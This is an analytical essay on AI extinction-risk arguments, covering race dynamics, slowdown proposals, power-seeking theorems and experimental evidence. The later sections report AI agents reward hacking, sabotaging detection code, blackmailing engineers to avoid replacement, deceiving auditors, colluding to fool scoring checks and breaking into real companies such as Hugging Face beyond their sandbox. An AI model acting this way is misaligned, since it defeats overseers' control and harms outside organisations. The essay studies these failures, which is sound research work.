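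But the model assumes that any team can reach total safety by slowing down enough, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for superintelligence built with present methods. If even the most careful team had a 90% chance of disaster and racing raised it to 95%, ending the race would help very little. If racing instead raised the chance from 2% to 40%, it would cause nearly all the danger. So the outcome depends mainly on racing only if people could build AI safely given enough time.

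The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. If disaster means extinction, a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as the death of everyone, including its own members. Few real competitors are that hostile to each other. They are more likely to race because they underestimate the danger, or because they trust themselves to handle it better than their rivals would.

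### Losing control without a takeover

Competition could also do harm without a disastrous launch. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, a company or government that relies on AI will tend to outcompete one that keeps people in charge.

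Each loss of influence makes the next more likely. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, and citizens with little economic power find it harder to win laws that protect them. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that even if the powerful AIs Amodei describes only took part in the economy, they would soon control a growing share of its resources and would in effect take over.

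Making every AI obey its owner would not prevent this, because each owner may have a good reason to replace people. A slowdown by the leading AI companies would not be enough either, although it would give societies more time to adapt. But this claim is also conditional, because it depends on AI being able to replace people almost everywhere, and on people failing to protect their position through taxes, property rights or laws that reserve some decisions for humans. It is also a claim about disempowerment, and does not establish whether people would then die.

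### Tools for slowing down

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in their own interest not to cooperate. It cites a promise in OpenAI's charter meant to avoid such a race. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and help it.

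In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

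The letter commits its signers to very little about extinction. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the default could sign it, and so could someone who gives it a 1% chance but wants a way to respond if that changes. OpenAI is similarly cautious in its statement of support, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It says AI development "may" at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it.

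### Amodei's plan

By September 2026 Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

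He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

On November 30, 2026, he followed this with an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarizes its five parts:

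- Companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

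Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the waiting period would not apply to safety work and that the essay doesn't propose specific threshold values. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The plan depends on a conditional claim. In the November essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

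In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work is enough. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, his main objection to stopping is that others would continue. If he wouldn't, he must believe that careful development is safe enough to be better than waiting, and Mowshowitz would like to see the evidence.

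### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a much longer halt, potentially lasting decades. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), and would allow runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> only with its approval and monitoring. Some existing models took more than the ban would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

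Better algorithms can produce a more capable AI from the same amount of computation, so the agreement would restrict some research too. To make cheating harder, it would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without a strong policy response, but the case for the draft agreement doesn't depend on that figure. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far less likely disasters that would kill far fewer people. Support for a drastic policy therefore doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is.

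A halt isn't necessarily the best response to a 10% risk, because regulation like Amodei's might reduce the risk enough with much less sacrifice. Scher and colleagues reject regulation because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. So their case for a halt relies on a pessimistic view of present methods, though a less extreme one than the book's.

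### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question whether the most advanced AI would determine what happens to everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit how fast its effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such bottlenecks, and say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe.

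Their view is also conditional, but on how well institutions adapt. They want a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. An earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology that people can control. It also calls superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

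Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This result is compatible with Amodei's report of faster progress, because AI can speed up a company's researchers without being able to replace them.

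Bottlenecks limit AI that can't do anything until people adopt it. They offer less protection against AI that acts without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. Competition also gives companies and governments a reason to remove bottlenecks, which is the process Kulveit and colleagues fear. So institutions could greatly reduce the harm from a race between moderately capable systems, but this doesn't answer the book's claim about an AI able to overpower every institution.

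### Whether racing is part of the baseline

People could end the race, since it consists of choices by companies and governments. But it can still be part of the baseline if those choices won't change unless somebody intervenes.

There is good evidence that companies and governments will keep racing. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

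Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf also criticizes the September essay for comparing outside evaluators to bank regulators, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November plan partly answers this criticism by giving the government power to block models, but that power requires a law.

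There are also signs that the race can change. According to Alberto, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators. Amodei notes that the White House has since encouraged similar steps across the industry and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These measures are modest. Mowshowitz observes that evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, and Anthropic's six-week delay is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

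For now, racing is part of what happens by default, so anyone who thinks it makes catastrophe likely is making a default claim, even if they describe the danger as conditional. Amodei is not making a default claim, because he thinks racing makes AI more dangerous but does not claim that it makes catastrophe more likely than not. He and MIRI agree that the present pace is reckless, but they disagree about how dangerous AI would be if people built it carefully.

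What counts as the default can also change. If the United States and China adopted binding limits on AI, today's claims that extinction is likely by default could stop being true, even if they had been right about where an unrestrained race would lead.

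## Whether most goals would lead an AI to seek power

Amodei calls the pessimists' case a vague argument about incentives, but philosophers and computer scientists have tried to make it precise. The argument combines two theses from Bostrom. Under one of them, the orthogonality thesis, an AI could be arbitrarily intelligent and want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron, to use the examples in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*.

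In the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some means "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying alive, keeping one's goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of the others.

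Gallow notes that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want anything else, but sets this worry aside to test the rest of the argument.

### Three claims about power

Bostrom's thesis moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and adds the stronger one that a catastrophe would require:

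1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Philosophers dispute even the claim that power is useful for most goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that whether it is depends on what it means to promote a goal, and that two existing accounts of promotion don't support a version of the claim that implies danger.

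But most agents might not pursue power even if it would be very useful to them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. When deciding whether to pursue something, an agent has to consider the time, effort and risks involved and what it could do instead, as well as the benefit of having it.

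Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable AI would fail less often and use up less of whatever it values, so some downsides would shrink regardless of its desires. But greater ability would not remove any objection the AI had to seizing power itself.

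Agents can also pursue power in moderation. Thorstad notes that very few people seek to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing as well as unrealistic. To support the third claim, pessimists must show that many AI systems would care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of control.

### Why a free choice usually wins

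A simple example shows why many researchers expect power to attract almost any agent. Suppose an agent must choose between one fixed outcome and a free choice among *k* others. Its preferences are random, so every ranking of the *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely, and there are no ties. The agent will prefer the free choice unless the fixed outcome is its favorite. Since each outcome is equally likely to be the favorite, the chance that it prefers the free choice is

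1 − 1/(*k* + 1) = *k*/(*k* + 1).

Suppose one possible outcome is shutdown and nine others are things an agent could bring about by staying on. Nine out of ten agents with random preferences will then prefer to stay on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, 99% will, even if no agent fears death or enjoys power.

The argument depends on symmetry, the assumption that swapping any two outcomes in a ranking produces another ranking that is just as likely. Developers try to break this symmetry. If they get 95% of their agents to rank shutdown first, those agents will accept it no matter how many alternatives they have.

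Symmetry also fails when some outcomes resemble each other. Suppose the nine alternatives are nine shades of paint for the same fence, and the agent doesn't care about the shade. It is then in effect comparing two outcomes, so it prefers the free choice only half the time.

The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much an agent would give up for a free choice. An agent that liked all ten outcomes almost equally would usually prefer to choose, but only slightly, so even a small drawback could outweigh that preference.

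### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their model has a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

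They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to earn future rewards from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can earn starting from *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total to an average reward per step.

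For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, the current state's power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. It applies when the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one, so that anything the agent could do in the smaller part has a counterpart in the larger. If you take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, at least as many of these versions favor entering the larger part as favor entering the smaller one. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

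Turner and colleagues apply a related result to the video game Pac-Man, replacing its usual score with other reward functions. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays in one final state forever. If it goes another way, it can reach thousands of lasting situations, so most reward functions favor avoiding the ghost. Researchers often model shutdown as the same kind of final state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing their long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown too.

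*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows how strong the tendency can be. In its simplified Pac-Man, the player ends up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Of the six orders, two make the ghost best and four make a fruit best, so two-thirds favor survival. This is the *k*/(*k* + 1) formula with *k* = 2.

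They also show that their result holds for agents that are not optimal, as long as changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They call such agents retargetable. They suspect that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, since developers want to train AI for many tasks.

Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes both papers. In it, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and estimates a roughly 70% chance that misaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years. Turner doesn't give the full case for this estimate, and it doesn't follow from the theorems, which don't cover which objectives developers will choose or how well training will work.

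Turner and colleagues are more cautious in the original paper. They write that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they don't yet know when seeking power in their sense would disempower others. There are also cases where seeking more power isn't optimal for most goals. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For the rest, it is a detour, and an action that leads to a state with a power of 2/3 is better.

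### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that the theorem supports a different premise from the one the argument needs, a problem he calls premise shifting. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity, but not why it wanted to. Turner and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. But power in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek.

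Thorstad is right about what the theorem proves, but resistance to shutdown is still a serious problem. An AI that resists is already in conflict with the people who want to switch it off. It might avoid shutdown without taking over the world, by persuading its developers or hiding a copy of itself.

One agent's power doesn't always limit another's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would accept anyone else's suggestion. Each person can get any topping, so they all have complete power over the order at once. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person's power does limit another's.

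In the next objection, Thorstad replaces the AI's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can move around in but never leave. It can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other part of the environment, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the earlier example, if 91 dream outcomes replaced the one shutdown outcome, 91% of random agents would choose Dreamland over the nine outcomes outside it.

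Defenders of the argument could accept this result, but then building a Dreamland would be an easy way to avoid the danger. Or they could reply that an intelligent AI would realize the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If 91 dream states are no more attractive than one shutdown state, we can learn little about what an AI will prefer by counting states.

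The argument could still work for an AI whose goals are about the outside world. Such an AI might treat every way of counting sheep as the same outcome but care a great deal about differences between outcomes elsewhere. Companies have a reason to build such an AI, because they want it to do real work. But the argument then depends on an assumption about what the AI will want, and the counting argument seemed to work without one.

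Thorstad also doubts that reassigning an agent's rewards reveals much about how the agent will behave, since it acts on the values it actually has. Suppose someone values helping an old lady cross the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these values were assigned to the four actions at random, a crime would have the highest value three-quarters of the time. That doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or has a 75% chance of committing a crime.

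Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say that finding one without dangerous incentives may still be hard. Thorstad expects that a superintelligence could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning or training data were far from perfect. Both claims are predictions about how well training works, which the theorem doesn't cover.

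An AI could also understand morality without acting on it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors for research and offered sensible moral reasons. Turner had already argued in a dissertation that an AI may know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. GPT-4o's answer shows that it understands the moral objection, but is weaker evidence of what a more powerful AI would do.

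### When an agent will choose more power

Tarsney uses a more general model than Turner's to try to identify what is true in the instrumental convergence thesis. In this model, an agent moves through a decision tree, and each branch makes certain lotteries available. A lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. The agent assigns every outcome a value, called its utility, and picks the available lottery with the highest average utility.

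Tarsney's random agent gets its utilities from a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike and gives every region of possible utilities some chance. The agent is also almost certain to care which outcome occurs. Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a rule that ranks branches:

- **Weak:** a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one.
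- **Strict:** it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch.
- **Absolute:** it chooses the higher-ranked branch with probability 1.

The result depends on what "more power" means. Tarsney considers two basic notions, and a looser version of each that allows swapping outcome labels before comparing the branches.

| Notion of power | The more powerful branch offers | Strongest convergence |
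|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other branch offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Room to improve on the other branch's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping labels | Strict |

Survival generally fits the inclusion notion, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. More money or computing power could fit the interiority notion if it improved the agent's chances at anything it tried. Real choices rarely fit either notion exactly, since nearly every action closes off some possibilities.

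Swapping labels makes more branches comparable, but the predictions are weaker. Suppose one branch leads to outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. The other branch offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and the second gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. The second branch has more power by permuted inclusion, but only agents that prefer B to A would choose it, and a random agent is as likely to prefer A as B.

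Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible pair of branches can predict a random agent's choices in this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine with about 8% each.

An agent might have to choose between ruling out one of ten outcomes and raising the chance of one to 25%, with the remaining outcomes equally likely in either case. If it considers nine outcomes perfect and one worthless, ruling out the worthless one guarantees a perfect outcome, while raising the chance of a perfect one leaves about an 8% chance of the worthless one. If it considers only one outcome perfect, it has a 25% chance of getting that outcome by raising its chance, but only 11% by ruling out another. Nobody can say which option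 a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals came from.

An agent with absolute power could guarantee any outcome, so both of these agents would welcome it. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, unless its prospects without that power are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to try. It may predict little about AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power.

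Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it might fail, but a simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose the agent assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It can accept a fixed outcome or take a gamble. With probability *q*, the gamble lets it choose freely among *k* other outcomes; otherwise, it gets something worth 0. The best of the *k* outcomes is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so the gamble is worth *q* × *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. This is also the probability that the agent prefers the gamble, because the fixed outcome's value has probability *x* of falling below any number *x* between 0 and 1.

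With nine alternatives, only 9% of these agents would try if their chance of success were 10%. That share rises to 45% at a 50% chance of success and 89% at a 99% chance. An AI could therefore become dangerous by becoming more capable, with no change in its goals. Even the 45% figure would be alarming, as Tarsney considers a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies more than enough to worry about.

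### Biases without guarantees

Gallow lets an AI care about how it achieves something as well as what it achieves. An AI calculating digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world. Gallow considers an AI, Sia, with random desires about every possible course of events. In a one-off choice between any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if its only options are disempowering humanity and leaving it alone, random desires don't make disempowerment the more likely choice.

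In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, and often prefers to keep its present desires. Suppose Sia can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from several others tomorrow. By the same *k*/(*k* + 1) argument, Sia will probably wait, since it would take today's prize only if it preferred that prize to all the others.

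Similar reasoning can favor an agent keeping its desires. Suppose Sia would definitely choose A if it changed its desires, but could choose A or B if it kept them. If Sia's desires for the possible results are independent and follow the same distribution, it has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

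These biases allow many exceptions. If Sia cares which of four options it takes in a one-off decision, it has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one. An option can also be more likely than others without being likely. Gallow points out that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

A preference for having more choices doesn't always favor survival either. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, Sia may be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

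It is also unclear whether wiping out humanity would give Sia more choices, since people create many situations that call for decisions. An attempt could also leave a lot to chance, because people might fight back in unpredictable ways. When having more choices conflicts with leaving less to chance, Gallow doesn't know which bias would be stronger. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome.

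Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis partly because the agents he models care only about final outcomes. If an AI also has strong random preferences about seizing power itself, those could outweigh power's usefulness and bring the odds that it seeks power closer to even. This suggests that developers could reduce the danger by giving an AI a strong, lasting aversion to seizing power, even if they couldn't get all its other goals right.

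### From random goals to trained goals

None of these results supports the claim that an AI would necessarily seek power. Gallow proves that in any realistic one-off decision, every option, including leaving humanity in control, would be the best one under infinitely many possible desires.

The results do support a presumption that an AI will seek power in a narrower set of cases. If all someone knows about an AI is that it has goals about final outcomes, pursues them competently, and could gain nearly absolute power without giving up much, they should expect it to seek that power. This is a default in the sense that it holds for most possible goals, and learning more about the AI's actual goals could overturn it.

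To forecast whether real AI systems will seek power, researchers need to know how training changes the likelihood. Among other things, they need to know how far ahead a trained AI's goals reach, how easily it is satisfied, and whether training gives it an aversion to seizing power that would last when it had a good chance of success.

The share of AI systems that would avoid shutdown depends on how training fails as well as how often. Suppose 90% of trained systems firmly prefer shutdown to nine alternatives, while training fails in the other 10% and leaves them with random preferences. Then 9% of all the systems would prefer to avoid shutdown. Increasing the alternatives from nine to 999 would raise this only to just under 10%, even though nearly all possible goals would now favor staying on. If failed training usually produced something close to the intended goals, so that half of the failures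 still preferred shutdown, the figure would be 5%.

A small failure rate could still be dangerous if companies build many systems. If 20 systems each had an independent 9% chance of preferring to avoid shutdown, there would be an 85% chance that at least one did. If a shared flaw meant that either all 20 or none had this preference, the chance that any did would be only 9%, but a failure would involve all 20 at once.

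## What present training methods have produced so far

Nobody can yet read a trained model's goals directly, so most evidence about what training produces comes from how models behave in experiments and accidents. A single case of bad behavior shows that present methods can produce it. The behavior must be common in models that companies train and use in the ordinary way to support the claim that these methods produce it by default. Behavior that appears only when researchers train a model to misbehave or leave it no acceptable option supports a weaker, conditional claim.

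### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered unrelated questions with dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% on a larger set they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

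In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the answers rather than from the code.

Some questions bring out the effect much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a way to teach a narrow task without this side effect. Among the strong runs, they found none that had learned the task equally well and was better aligned overall. They could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be from the model's internal activity on that question before the extra training.

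These experiments show that misalignment can happen and that a small amount of data can cause it. They provide little evidence of how often it happens by default, because companies don't normally train models to sabotage their users. The results give some support to both sides. If a few thousand bad examples can change a model's general character, developers could make a model worse by accident, but good examples might improve it just as broadly.

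### Cheating during training

Developers are more likely to cause misalignment by accident through reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding model might make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training program that they knew it could cheat on. Once the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misalignment. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but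 most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

This result is closer to a default than the insecure code result, because flawed training tasks are common and nobody rewarded the sabotage. It also resembles Cotra's prediction that models will learn to do whatever earns reward rather than what developers want. But the researchers chose tasks with known flaws and told the model about them, so the 12% figure doesn't apply to ordinary models. The success of the simple remedy also suggests that the harm came partly from what the model learned about itself by doing something forbidden.

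### Staged dilemmas

Other experiments test finished models in invented situations. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of the best-known one. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that an engineer was having an affair and would soon replace the model with another AI system. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios of this kind. VentureBeat reports that leading models used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both a threat to themselves and a conflict over their goals. So training at more than one company has produced this behavior.

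The high rates depend on how the researchers built the scenarios. Anthropic says the researchers deliberately left the models no ethical way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical means when they had them. At the time, the company knew of no cases of this behavior in real use. The experiment therefore shows that safety training failed under unusual provocation, but not how often a model would face such a situation or create one.

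Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar dependence on instructions in 2025. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements and broke explicit promises, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. Telling GPT-5 that it had only one goal significantly affected how deceptive it was.

Developers have since worked on these failures but haven't eliminated them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. In July 2026 Anthropic published four new case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers.

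### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incidents so far happened without anyone staging a dilemma. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can use one specified flaw to break into a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

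OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs have this problem. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days trying to understand or fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

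The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
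| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A few showed restraint, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to use email login details from a hacked system to ask a dataset's owner for access. The investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

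The agents' interest in computers and login details fits the thesis of instrumental convergence, because these would help with almost any task. Their attitude to survival fits a simple version of the thesis less well, since some agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining them, to get information for the others. This shows that present AI systems don't always protect themselves. It doesn't refute the thesis, because survival is supposed to be useful only as a means, and several of these agents had concluded that they had little chance of success anyway. The agents also rarely tried to deceive people, and aimed most of their deception at automated checks.

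How common the behavior was depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. But most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an experimental OpenAI model that was unusually persistent and not intended for release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. Hundreds of copies of one model reading the same messages are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separately trained models would be.

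The incident therefore shows that present methods have produced agents that knowingly break rules on a large scale when they can't complete their tasks. That condition is special, but OpenAI created it by accident and it could easily recur. METR did not investigate how training led to the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

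### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic checked its own records for similar events and, in July 2026, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In each of the three, Claude had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems during a hacking exercise. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published a detailed assessment. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity.

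Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after accidentally making its task impossible and repeatedly trying and failing to give up.

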